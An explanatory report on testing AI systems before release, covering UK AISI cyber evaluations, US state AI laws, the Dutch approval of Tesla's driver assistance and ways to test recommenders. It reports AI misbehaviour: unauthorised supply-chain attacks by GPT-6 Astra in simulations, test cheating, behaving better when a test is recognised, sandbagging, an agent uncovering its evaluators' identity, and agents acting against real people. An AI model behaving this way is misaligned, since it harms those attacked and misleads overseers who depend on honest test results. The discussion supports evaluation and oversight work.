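AISI says that its results also support OpenAI's own risk rating. Under the company's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. In August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for the unreleased Astra. By November it had decided that both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, met the threshold, and it released them with safeguards. The government test thus independently confirmed a danger that the developer had already declared,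 and the public could read the results two weeks after the model went on sale.

A cyber range measures what a model can do when told to attack, but another AISI evaluation measured what GPT-6 Astra would do without such an instruction. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated open-source software projects in 29.2% of the simulations. AISI found that it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI published the evaluation on 28 September, when GPT-6 Astra was already available.

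### What three state laws require

The federal scheme is voluntary, but three states have compulsory rules for the largest developers. None of those rules requires a government test or lets the state block a release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises those assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees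 who raise concerns.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, it will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

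The framework, California's release report and the summaries of internal risks are due before or at release, though the summaries follow their own schedule. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. Audits are annual, so a developer could train and release a model between two of them.

These laws do not require a test, but they still have some force. A developer that breaks its own published framework violates California's law, so if the framework promises an outside test before every major release, the state can act when the developer skips one. But the developer writes the framework, and a cautious legal department will prefer a vague promise.

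### Is a month long enough?

SecureBio had 22 days between first access and release, and the American order allows at most 30 days before the trusted partners get the model. Whether that is enough time depends on the work testers have done beforehand.

Computing time rarely limits testing, and reading the results takes longer. Twelve GPT-6 Astra runs of median length would take 21 days one after another, but about two days side by side. Twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs at the median cost come to roughly $2,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Although much of that is the same text processed repeatedly, nobody can read twelve such records in full. AISI has released software that helps evaluators decide which parts of an agent's work to examine closely.

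Building the test takes longest. An institute that began to design Zero Energy on the day it received a model would have finished about four months after the 30 days ran out. Once the range is ready, a month is plenty of time. A short access period therefore does little harm when testers know the danger in advance, but much more when a model has an ability that nobody expected. The 90 days in the May draft would have helped with unexpected abilities.

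### Why a failed attempt proves little

A model's score depends on elicitation, which is the tester's effort to bring out the model's abilities. The tester decides what tools the model gets, how the instructions are worded and how many tokens the model may use. A capable model looks harmless if the tester puts in too little effort.

AISI has shown that raising the usual limits on computation changes how capable AI agents appear and how fast they seem to be improving. In The Last Ones, a 32-step test, models completed more steps as AISI raised the budget, up to 100 million tokens. Stopping at 10 million tokens would have underestimated their ability.

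Supporting software can matter as much. The consulting firm Booz Allen asked 18 models to break into a live test network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a cheap harness, a program that organises a model's work and passes it the right tools, then closed the gap. Booz Allen's first ranking had partly measured how well each model performed without a harness.

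A success is therefore much better evidence than a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Under the American order, a test result decides whether a model is "covered", so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold if the NSA's testers gave it a small budget of time or tokens. They could reduce this risk by setting the threshold well below the ability that worries them and by testing with the kind of harness a determined attacker would use.

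Testers need to check successes too. In all its cyber evaluations, AISI found cheating, where a model reaches the goal by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. A tester who counts only the final scores will overrate such a model, so someone has to read enough of the record to see how it reached the goal.

### When the model changes after the test

One model name can cover several checkpoints. After its first report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Anyone who relied on the earlier report would have underestimated the newer checkpoint.

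Safeguards can change even faster. After AISI bypassed all of GPT-5.5's protections, OpenAI updated them several times. The Decoder reported that a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying how well the final version worked. The public therefore had no independent evidence about the new safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o raised the same problem after release.

Developers should still be allowed to change a model after a test begins. SecureBio's test was useful because OpenAI changed the model in response. Testers need time to repeat the affected tests, and their reports, like sandbox exit reports, should identify the exact version behind each result. A developer can supply a list of the active safeguards and a short digital fingerprint of the weights, which changes if any weight changes. Neither the federal order nor California's law requires this.

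### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is under evaluation and behave better than usual. This is a problem for tests of conduct, which are meant to show how the model behaves in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of ordinary situations but recognises 60% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 12% of cases:

$$0.4\times30\%+0.6\times0\%=12\%$$

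Recognition does not always lead to better behaviour, so testers cannot simply correct the score by a fixed amount.

Hiding the signs of a test is hard. In April 2026 AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator, and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

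Tests of ability are less affected when a model knows it is being tested, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, even if it knew the network was fake. A model could still fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has evaluated ten methods for detecting it.

More realistic tests would be harder for a model to detect, but they can also be more dangerous. In one AISI exercise, which compared two cyber ranges using seven models and 122 runs, AI agents took sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and later described security changes to its tests. Zero Energy ran without internet access, which protects outsiders but may let a model detect the test, because company networks are normally connected to the internet.

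### Use inside the company

A developer's staff can start using a model before any outside tester sees it. They may ask it to write code, run experiments or help train its successor, often with broader access to computers than a customer would allow. Such use carries risk whether or not the model has been released, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a new alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, and monitoring of everything an agent does, including its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment. These precautions are sensible, but the company that wants to use the model also designs the evaluation and judges the result.

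The American order is badly timed for this risk. Its 30 days are counted back from a planned release to "other trusted partners", so they may never apply to a model that a company keeps for itself. California's summaries of internal risk come closer to covering it, but they give officials only the developer's findings, without access to test the model.

Developers can fairly reply that they have to run a model to learn whether it is safe, and that an outside test before every internal experiment would halt research. A test before wide internal use would be less disruptive. The order already lets developers approach the government about models under development, so a willing company could arrange such a test now without a new law. The tester should receive the version that staff will use, with the same safeguards and access to tools, because the version prepared for customers may be much more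 restricted.

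## How did a regulator approve a driving system that learned from data?

Unlike the government testers of foundation models, European vehicle authorities can keep a product off the market. A carmaker may not sell a car or a driver assistance system in the EU until one of these authorities has granted type approval. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them once they are on the road.

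On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The system steers, brakes and accelerates in cities and on motorways. Its neural networks learned to drive largely from recordings made by Tesla's cars. RDW tested the system as a finished product and measured how it drove.

### What the approval covers

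RDW stressed in April that a car with this system is not self-driving. The driver remains responsible for everything the car does. The driver's hands need not be on the wheel, but sensors check that they are free to take it and that the driver's eyes are on the road. The system warns an inattentive driver and, if the warnings don't help, becomes unavailable for a while. RDW therefore had to decide only whether the software and an attentive driver are safe together, not whether the software drives safely alone.

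The approval applies to the European software. RDW says the American versions have different functions and are not directly comparable. Tesla trains the networks centrally and sends new versions to the cars, which do not learn individually on the road. Each version does not change once trained, so RDW could test a specific system.

One of the approval's two legal foundations is UN Regulation 171, which covers "driver control assistance systems" that help with steering and speed while the driver supervises. Electrek (2026) reports that it requires measures against overreliance, including visual, audible and tactile warnings. The maker must also report safety-critical incidents and send the authority a performance report at least once a year, which RDW has temporarily changed to once a month.

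Tesla's system does not fully comply with Regulation 171 because it allows hands-off driving while the car starts manoeuvres by itself, including outside motorways. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), a letter to the European Commission, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) says these functions appear to go beyond even a forthcoming amendment to the regulation.

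For the parts that did not comply, RDW used Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, an exemption for new technology. The applicant must provide test results showing that the system is at least as safe as the rules require. At first, the approval is valid only in the country that grants it. Other member states may recognise it, and the Commission can extend it to the whole EU after a vote by the member states. Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, its hands-off system for motorways.

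### Eighteen months of testing

RDW spent more than 18 months on the assessment. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its own testing on tracks and public roads took over 3,000 hours and included more than 1,000 test runs. The tests covered busy city traffic, many types of road and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system. Most of that distance must have come from Tesla's test cars, because RDW would have had to average 600 km/h to cover it in 3,000 hours.

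RDW compared the data from these test cars with data from the newest Teslas without the system. It checked whether Tesla's data were complete, accurate and verifiable, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

The comparison group was sensible because both sets of cars were modern and met European safety rules, so better brakes or airbags could not explain a difference. The drivers are a bigger problem, because people who drive test cars probably watch the system more closely than owners do. RDW has not published which outcomes it compared or how large the differences were. In April it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June it called it "at least as safe".

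RDW's published account covers only the system's behaviour, using road data, test runs and statistics. It does not describe the recordings that Tesla trained on, the training process or the networks themselves, though officials may have asked about these in confidence. RDW could have made the same public case for a system that ran entirely on rules written by engineers.

Behavioural tests work for any kind of software, but 1,000 runs cannot include every situation. A tester who knew that Tesla's recordings contained few trams or few snow-covered cycle lanes, for example, could have tested those first. ETSC asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other member states, but the published account does not mention either.

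### What 24 million kilometres can show

In June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since approval "without any relevant incidents". The strength of this evidence depends on how rare such incidents would be anyway.

Suppose incidents are independent of one another and happen at a constant rate of $r$ per kilometre. The chance of seeing none in $n$ kilometres is then $e^{-rn}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

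$$e^{-rn}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 24 million km, it gives an upper bound of one incident per 8 million km. The true rate could be far lower, but the record doesn't show that. Even if the test cars had no incidents in their 1.8 million km before approval, that distance alone would give an upper bound of only one per 600,000 km.

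Deaths are much rarer than that. About 20,000 people die on EU roads each year, and vehicles there travel very roughly 3.3 trillion km, which makes about six deaths per billion km. At that rate, 24 million km of ordinary driving would cause 0.14 deaths on average, with an 87% chance of none. We would therefore expect average drivers in average vehicles to cover this distance without a death.

To show with 95% confidence that the system's death rate is no higher than the EU average, the cars would need to drive about 500 million km without a single death:

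$$n=\frac{3}{6\times10^{-9}}=5\times10^{8}\text{ km}$$

At the pace of the first ten weeks, Dutch Teslas would take nearly four years to drive the required distance. Showing an improvement would take longer still. If the system cut deaths by a fifth, 11 billion km would give only about an even chance of showing any improvement at the same confidence. The EU average also includes old cars and motorcycles, so a fair comparison with new cars would require more driving.

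RDW could not have waited for such evidence, because collecting it requires putting the system on the road. More frequent events, such as minor collisions or sudden driver interventions, can reveal a problem much sooner. But RDW has published no counts of these events, and the public figures have two further weaknesses.

The distance is uncertain because RDW does not say whether the system was on for all 24 million km. That total averages about nine kilometres per car per day, which is low for all of a car's driving, so RDW probably meant distance with the system on. If the system was on for only half of it, the bound on the incident rate would weaken to one incident per 4 million km.

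RDW has also not defined "relevant". By December it had changed its wording to say that there had been no relevant incidents that required it to intervene, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026). As NodoZone points out, this does not mean the system made no mistakes or that drivers never had to take over.

Tesla's figures suggest that the definition of a "relevant" collision matters. Reuters reported that the company had analysed more than 100 million km of driving between April and August in the Netherlands and four other countries. Cars with the system had 12 collisions, three of them on highways, while manually driven vehicles had 627. These counts are hard to compare without the distance each group drove, but if the system was on for about 100 million km, it had one collision per 8.3 million km. At that rate, the chance of no collision in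 24 million km is about 6%, and it would be lower if the system had driven only part of the total. RDW's ten weeks may have been lucky, but it's more likely that some collisions did not count as "relevant".

### When Tesla changes the software

The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same. If Tesla retrains the networks, the kilometres already driven are evidence about the old weights, and each version may be replaced before it has driven 500 million km. The value of the approval therefore depends on how RDW handles updates.

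UN Regulation 156 sets the rules for software updates to vehicles. It requires the maker to have a software update management system, a set of procedures that an authority audits and certifies for up to three years. Before an update, the maker has to take several steps:

- It identifies which vehicles will receive the update and whether their hardware is compatible.
- It assesses and records whether the update affects an approved system, or adds or changes functions.
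- If the change affects the approval, it goes to the authority, which may have to extend the approval or grant a new one.
- It keeps a register of the software versions, with data that let an inspector verify that a file is the right one.

Owners must also receive information about the update, and a failed installation must leave the vehicle in a safe state. A retrained network is a different file, so the change would be detectable from the verification data in the register.

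In November 2026, RDW approved an update to the system. Tesla had requested the changes, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the fullest account. The update cut the maximum speed offset, the percentage by which drivers can let the car exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10%. The offset now returns to zero every time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default. The screen and manual now use the system's new name.

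On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, the highest speed under the old setting was 150 km/h, and it is now 110 km/h. RDW concluded that the update would not harm how the system works or how the car drives. It did not amend the approval document because the original approval still applied under the same conditions, and it informed nine other countries that had recognised the approval. Tesla then sent the update to the cars over the air.

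An official can easily check a change like this by selecting the highest offset and driving. A retrained network is much harder to check, because retraining that improves lane changes may worsen behaviour at roundabouts, and a description of the update need not mention roundabouts. Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to assess the effects of an update, but it does not specify how many test runs a retrained network needs. The manufacturer also makes the first judgement on whether a change matters. RDW has not explained publicly how it treats retrained versions. It could repeat a fixed set of its 1,000 runs on each version and add some runs that Tesla has not seen. Medical regulators can instead approve a plan for retraining in advance.

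### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla began the approval process in November 2024 with a letter to RDW that linked to its own safety report. In June 2026, Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that the company had presented such statistics to the Dutch and Swedish authorities, including claims that the system was up to ten times safer than human drivers and could have saved 32,000 lives. Gore-Langton's *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026) reports that ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called the data misleading marketing.

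NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) describes flaws in Tesla's safety comparison. For its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag, but it compared them with US statistics that include milder crashes. If two identical groups of cars each have 100 crashes over the same distance, and airbags go off in 20 crashes in each group, counting only the airbag crashes in one group makes it look five times safer. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older.

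RDW says these figures did not affect its decision. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that they "played no part in the RDW's positive assessment" and refused to pause the approval. RDW did use Tesla's European driving data, which it says it validated.

The answer is convincing for the American figures, since RDW's comparison with other new Teslas avoids the problem of old cars. Outsiders cannot judge whether the European data had flaws of their own, because RDW keeps its evaluation secret. Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026) describes emails in which Tesla sought confirmation that RDW would "never" release a document about the system. RDW says it decided on its own to withhold the evaluation, to protect Tesla's commercial secrets. Regulators in six other European countries are also withholding their information.

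Commercial secrecy is a good reason to withhold the networks and the training recordings, but it hardly applies to the number of kilometres, collisions and driver interventions in each group of cars, because a competitor could learn very little from those figures about how to build the system.

### The road-safety objections

ETSC doubts that the system adds any safety benefit to the automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping aids that European law already requires in new cars. It says independent research has found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents additional crashes. RDW's claim that correct use "makes a positive contribution to road safety" may be true, but comparing the system with other assistance systems can't establish it.

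ETSC also cites two US investigations, one into the system running red lights and the other into its failure to warn drivers when glare or something else impairs the cameras. RDW can fairly reply that the European software is different, so the American cases don't prove a European defect. But for the same reason, American safety statistics aren't evidence that the European version is safe. RDW should be able to say whether it tested for both faults.

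Overreliance is a more serious problem, because the approval depends on an attentive driver. ETSC (2026) wrote to national ministers in June that the US National Transportation Safety Board had linked overreliance on assisted driving to two fatal crashes. ETSC asked how RDW had assessed the risk over months of ordinary use.

The crash rate depends on the driver's attention as well as the software. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and the driver fails to correct one in 10,000 of them. There would be one crash per 10 million km. If drivers grow used to the system and miss one mistake in 1,000, there would be one crash per million km with the same software. Better software can make drivers less attentive, because they have to intervene less often. The camera that watches the driver should reduce this effect, but measuring by how much requires data from ordinary owners.

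### The vote on 15 December

An EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. By the start of December, the Netherlands and 11 other countries, most of them small, had approved the system nationally. Germany and France together have about a third of the population, so without them Tesla would need almost every other country.

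Germany asked Tesla to rename the system and limit the speed offset to 10% (Herger, *Germany Reaches an Agreement with Tesla and Plans to Approve FSD Soon*, 2026). ETSC had gone further in September and asked governments to reject two speed functions outright (ETSC, *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026). Tesla accepted the German conditions. It also introduced earlier attention warnings and required drivers to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

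The Commission was still not satisfied. According to Jakobi, it wrote in a letter that everyone involved considers further technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns before an EU-wide release. Meanwhile, the committee's discussion moved to 15 December (Reuters, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026).

France at first opposed the system, then announced its own tests, and on 4 December said it would vote in favour. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that the French ministry asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely in France and attend promptly to drivers' feedback. None of the conditions governments have announced requires new tests when Tesla retrains the networks, or publication of RDW's evidence.

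The vote will affect more than one company. According to ETSC, if the Commission authorises the system, Article 40 of the same EU regulation requires it to start adapting the general rules, in this case by proposing amendments to UN Regulation 171. ETSC wants a public discussion first, because the committee meets in private. If the member states reject the system, the national approvals, including the Dutch one, will lapse after six months.

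## How can a recommender be tested before live users have trained it?

RDW could test Tesla's system on a track because a red light is the same whatever software is in the car. A recommender has no equivalent of a track, because testers want to know how people will react to the videos, songs or posts it picks, and nobody has seen its picks before launch. Those reactions are also its training data, so a new recommender has to start from records that an older one produced.

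Developers have four ways to test a recommender before live users have trained it. They can replay old records, use them to estimate how a different system would have performed, run the new system on simulated users, or show it to a small group of real users. The methods become more realistic in that order, and only the live trial puts users at risk.

### Replaying old records

In a replay, the developer trains the new recommender on part of the old records and checks how well it predicts what users did in the rest. The test is inexpensive and quickly reveals a model that is broken or very inaccurate. A regulator could also give the recommender the viewing histories of a thousand teenagers and count the dieting videos among its first suggestions. Later suggestions would depend on how the teenagers reacted to the first ones, which can't be learned from the records.

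Replay also favours systems that resemble the old one, because users could only click on what they saw. Suppose the old system showed item A 900 times and got 45 clicks, and showed item B 100 times and got 8 clicks. If the test gives a point whenever the new recommender picks the item that a user clicked, a system that always picks A scores 45 out of 53 and one that always picks B scores 8. Yet users clicked B more often when they saw it, 8% of the time against 5% for A.

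Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, compared such scores with later performance for 11 recommenders in six simulated environments. They trained each recommender on a set of old ratings, let it recommend items to simulated users, and retrained it repeatedly on the ratings it received. In one environment, each item a user consumed raised their interest in its topic and lowered their interest in other topics, although too much repetition bored them.

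Recommenders with better scores on the old data generally earned higher ratings afterwards. But past a certain point, a better score came with little improvement in ratings, and the ranking of the recommenders changed with the amount of starting data. The experiment probably makes replay look more reliable than it would be in practice, because Krauth and colleagues drew the starting ratings from random pairs of users and items, whereas real records cover only what an older system showed. They also cite several studies of deployed recommenders in which offline and online results disagreed.

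Their measure of success would not suit a regulator either. In the environment with shifting tastes, a recommender could earn higher ratings by repeating a topic until the user liked it more, so narrowing a user's interests could count as good performance.

### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation corrects for what the old system chose to show. It gives more weight to recommendations that the new system would make more often, and less to those it would make rarely. The standard formula, inverse propensity scoring, is

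$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i)}$$

- $\hat V$ is the estimated click rate of the new system.
- $n$ is the number of recommendations in the records, and $a_i$ is the item in recommendation $i$.
- $r_i$ is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not.
- $\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i)$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i)$ are the probabilities that the old and new systems would show that item to that user.

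In the example, assume that the old system chose at random and showed every user A with a probability of 90% and B with a probability of 10%. The new system would show B 90% of the time. Each click on A then counts for a ninth of a click, and each click on B counts for nine:

$$\hat V=\frac{45\times\frac{0.1}{0.9}+8\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}}{1000}=\frac{5+72}{1000}=7.7\%$$

The new system's estimated click rate is well above the old system's 5.3%, but it depends heavily on eight real clicks, which account for 72 of the 77 weighted clicks. If four of those eight people had scrolled past, the estimate would be 4.1%, below the old system's rate. The 95% margin of error is about 4.8 percentage points either way, compared with about 1.7 points if the new system made 1,000 recommendations to real users.

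No correction can help with an item that the old system never showed, because its old probability is zero, which the formula can't divide by, and there are no clicks to weight. Suppose the new system would show a new item, C, half the time and divide the other half between A and B as before. Adding up the recorded clicks gives 3.85%, which is right only if nobody clicks on C. If everybody clicked on it, the true rate would be 53.85%, and the records can't narrow this range.

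Long sequences cause a similar problem, and they matter most to a regulator worried about a feed that shows a teenager one sad video after another. If B is a sad video, the old system would show five in a row in one of every 100,000 sequences of five, and the new one would do so in 59% of them. The estimate would therefore depend on a few sequences from the old system, each given a weight of about 59,000.

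Drawing on experience at the travel site Booking.com, Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini report in *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021) that estimating a new system's performance from an old system's records works reasonably well only if the two systems are similar. The method therefore suits a small adjustment to an existing feed. It also requires the old system to have made some choices at random and recorded their probabilities, so a regulator who wants such estimates has to ask for those records well in advance.

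### Simulated users

A simulation replaces the missing user reactions with a model of how people behave. Bernardi and colleagues point out that it lets testers change things that a company can't control in a live experiment, such as users' preferences. A regulator could simulate a thousand 14-year-olds who linger on videos about loneliness and see what the feed recommends to them, without involving any real children. The reliability of the results depends on how closely the simulated users behave like real 14-year-olds.

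Google ran an unusually thorough check of such a model on YouTube Music, which asks new users to pick artists they like. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on records of earlier sign-ups and on what the same people listened to in the following weeks. The networks generated imaginary users with musical tastes and simulated, for each artist on the screen, whether the user would select it and whether they would continue. The team connected these simulated users to the real YouTube Music software through test accounts and kept the simulated data separate from real users' data.

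The team then tested a new way of choosing artists that favoured those a user seemed likely to select. They compared the simulation with a live experiment and with what happened after launch. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Users | Change in artists selected | Change in artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
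| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the final figures than the live experiment did, which is impressive. Its narrower range is not strong evidence of accuracy, though, because the range covers only chance variation among simulated users. A developer can shrink it by simulating another million users, but that won't correct any error in how the model represents people's behaviour.

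Hsu and colleagues also asked whether simulation could rank three versions that gave different weight to variety. They ran one large live experiment and treated three periods within it as separate small tests. These produced three different rankings, only one of which matched the full experiment's. The simulation also matched the full experiment's ranking, but a random guess would do so one time in six, and the differences were all within the margins of error. For the winning version, the simulation predicted 2.35% more selections, while the full experiment measured 0.79% more.

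Conditions were favourable because the new versions resembled old ones and choosing artists at sign-up is a short task that each person does once. Hsu and colleagues say that the method can't guarantee good predictions in general. A platform with no earlier version would have no records to build the simulated users from. Success at predicting artist choices is also no evidence that a simulation can predict compulsive viewing.

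More recent simulators tell a language model to behave like a particular person. *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which language models behaved much like samples of real people and kept up a consistent character. Members of the team built two such simulators in 2025, one that gave its simulated users personalities and another that let their behaviour change over time.

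Ma and colleagues nonetheless warn that the realism of simulated users can mislead. Researchers often can't tell why a simulated user made a choice, or whether a different prompt, model or setting would have changed it. Language models also respond differently depending on a person's language, education and culture, so a simulation may misrepresent the groups a regulator wants to protect.

Ma and colleagues' remedy is to write down each simulated person's characteristics, record every action and the reason the model gave for it, and have a human do the same task for comparison. The human plays an assigned character and picks items from a fixed list. When the choices differ, the tester works out whether the model departed from the description, the description was vague, or the human read it differently. Ma and colleagues offer this as a way to diagnose faults and do not treat a single comparison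 as statistical validation. They report no measurements of how faithful the simulated users are.

Even a perfect match in this exercise would show only that the model behaves like an adult volunteer who pretends to be a depressed teenager for half an hour. It wouldn't show that the model behaves like a real depressed teenager, who might lie awake scrolling. Simulators of this kind are useful for finding situations worth testing properly, but a regulator shouldn't accept them as proof that a feed is safe for teenagers.

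### A small A/B test

In an A/B test, the platform randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ only in the feed they receive. Bernardi and colleagues call such experiments the gold standard for evaluation, but note that a company can run only a few at once and that the results may not hold when conditions change.

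The size of the test determines which harms it can detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a common rule of thumb for the number of users in each group is

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average rate in the two groups and $\delta$ is the difference between them. If a new feed raises the share of teenagers who use the app after midnight from 20% to 22%, about 6,600 teenagers in each group are enough. If it raises the share who harm themselves from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000, the test needs about 800,000 in each. Nobody should run that second test, since its purpose would be to wait for the injuries.

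A small test also misses effects that appear only when everyone has the new version. For example, creators have little reason to make angrier videos when only 1% of users get a feed that rewards outrage, but they have more reason when all users get it. A short test has a similar problem, because people may try a new feature out of curiosity and drop it later, or form a habit only after the test has ended.

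The control group, which keeps the old version, can also be the group at risk. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, describes an internal TikTok review that Bloomberg reported. TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide, though the account doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him. The case shows why a test of a safety measure needs a rule for stopping early, and why a platform should think hard before putting children in the control group.

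### What to measure besides clicks

Platforms usually judge a new feed by clicks, viewing time and similar signs of engagement. These can improve while some users are worse off. For example, if 100 people each watch for an hour a day, and with a new feed two of them start to watch for three hours while the rest don't change, average viewing time rises by 4%. The company may regard this as a success, although the whole increase comes from two people who may have lost control of their viewing.

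Facebook found that a change to the ranking formula can have effects that engagement figures don't reveal. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) recounts that the company gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a "like". Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content. Facebook eventually reversed it, and users then received less of this material.

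Meßmer and Degeling propose turning each broad risk into a testable scenario that names the person affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequences. For example, "harm to mental well-being" becomes a young adult in a personal crisis whose timeline shows too much content about self-harm, and a tester can count those posts. The auditor then develops several possible measurements and picks the best.

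Short trials measure what a feed shows and how people use it much better than they measure its long-term effects on them.

| Concern | What a trial of a few weeks can detect | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use | More use at night, more frequent opening of the app, longer sessions | Whether the habit lasts, and its effects on sleep and health |
| Exposure of minors | The share of videos about sadness or body image in their feeds, and long runs of similar videos | Rare injuries and slow changes in mental health |
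| Political skew | How often the feed shows posts from each party to comparable users | Changes in opinions or votes, and in what politicians choose to post |

With access to the trained system, testers could fairly easily use this method to check whether X's feed favours right-wing content, as Gregor Wiedemann suspects. It would be far harder to determine whether the feed changes an election result.

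### The EU's duty to assess risks before launch

EU law requires the largest platforms to consider these risks before some launches. Article 34 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the Digital Services Act (DSA), applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. They must assess "systemic risks" from their design and algorithms at least once a year, and before they deploy functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

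The platform carries out the assessment itself. It sends its reports to the European Commission and the national regulator as soon as they are complete, according to the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*. The public sees them up to three months after the platform receives its outside auditor's report.

Article 34 does not define a "critical" impact or prescribe a test. It also refers to new functions, and retraining a model overnight changes its weights but probably does not add a function. The annual assessment still covers the recommender, but the platform may have replaced the model many times by then.

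### TikTok Lite

The duty to assess a feature before launch had an early trial in April 2024, when TikTok released a new app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends. The case ran as follows, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024):

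- On 22 April, the Commission opened formal proceedings because TikTok had not provided a risk assessment for the launch. It also warned that it intended to suspend the rewards programme.
- By 24 April, TikTok had suspended the programme voluntarily.
- On 5 August, the Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme permanently legally binding. TikTok also promised not to launch another programme that would get round the withdrawal.

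The Commission was worried that the rewards could be addictive, especially for children. It closed the case, its first completed under the DSA, after 105 days. TikTok did not admit breaking the law (The Independent, 2024), so the case does not establish what a proper assessment would have contained.

TikTok couldn't have written a convincing one from old records. Replay and off-policy evaluation both need users' past reactions, and the new programme, like item C in the example above, would have had none. Simulated users would have responded to the points in whatever way their designers assumed. The most direct evidence would have come from a small trial that recorded night-time use and how often people opened the app. The rewards might also have affected the feed, because "likes" that earn points could become training data even though they are a poor guide to what someone enjoys.

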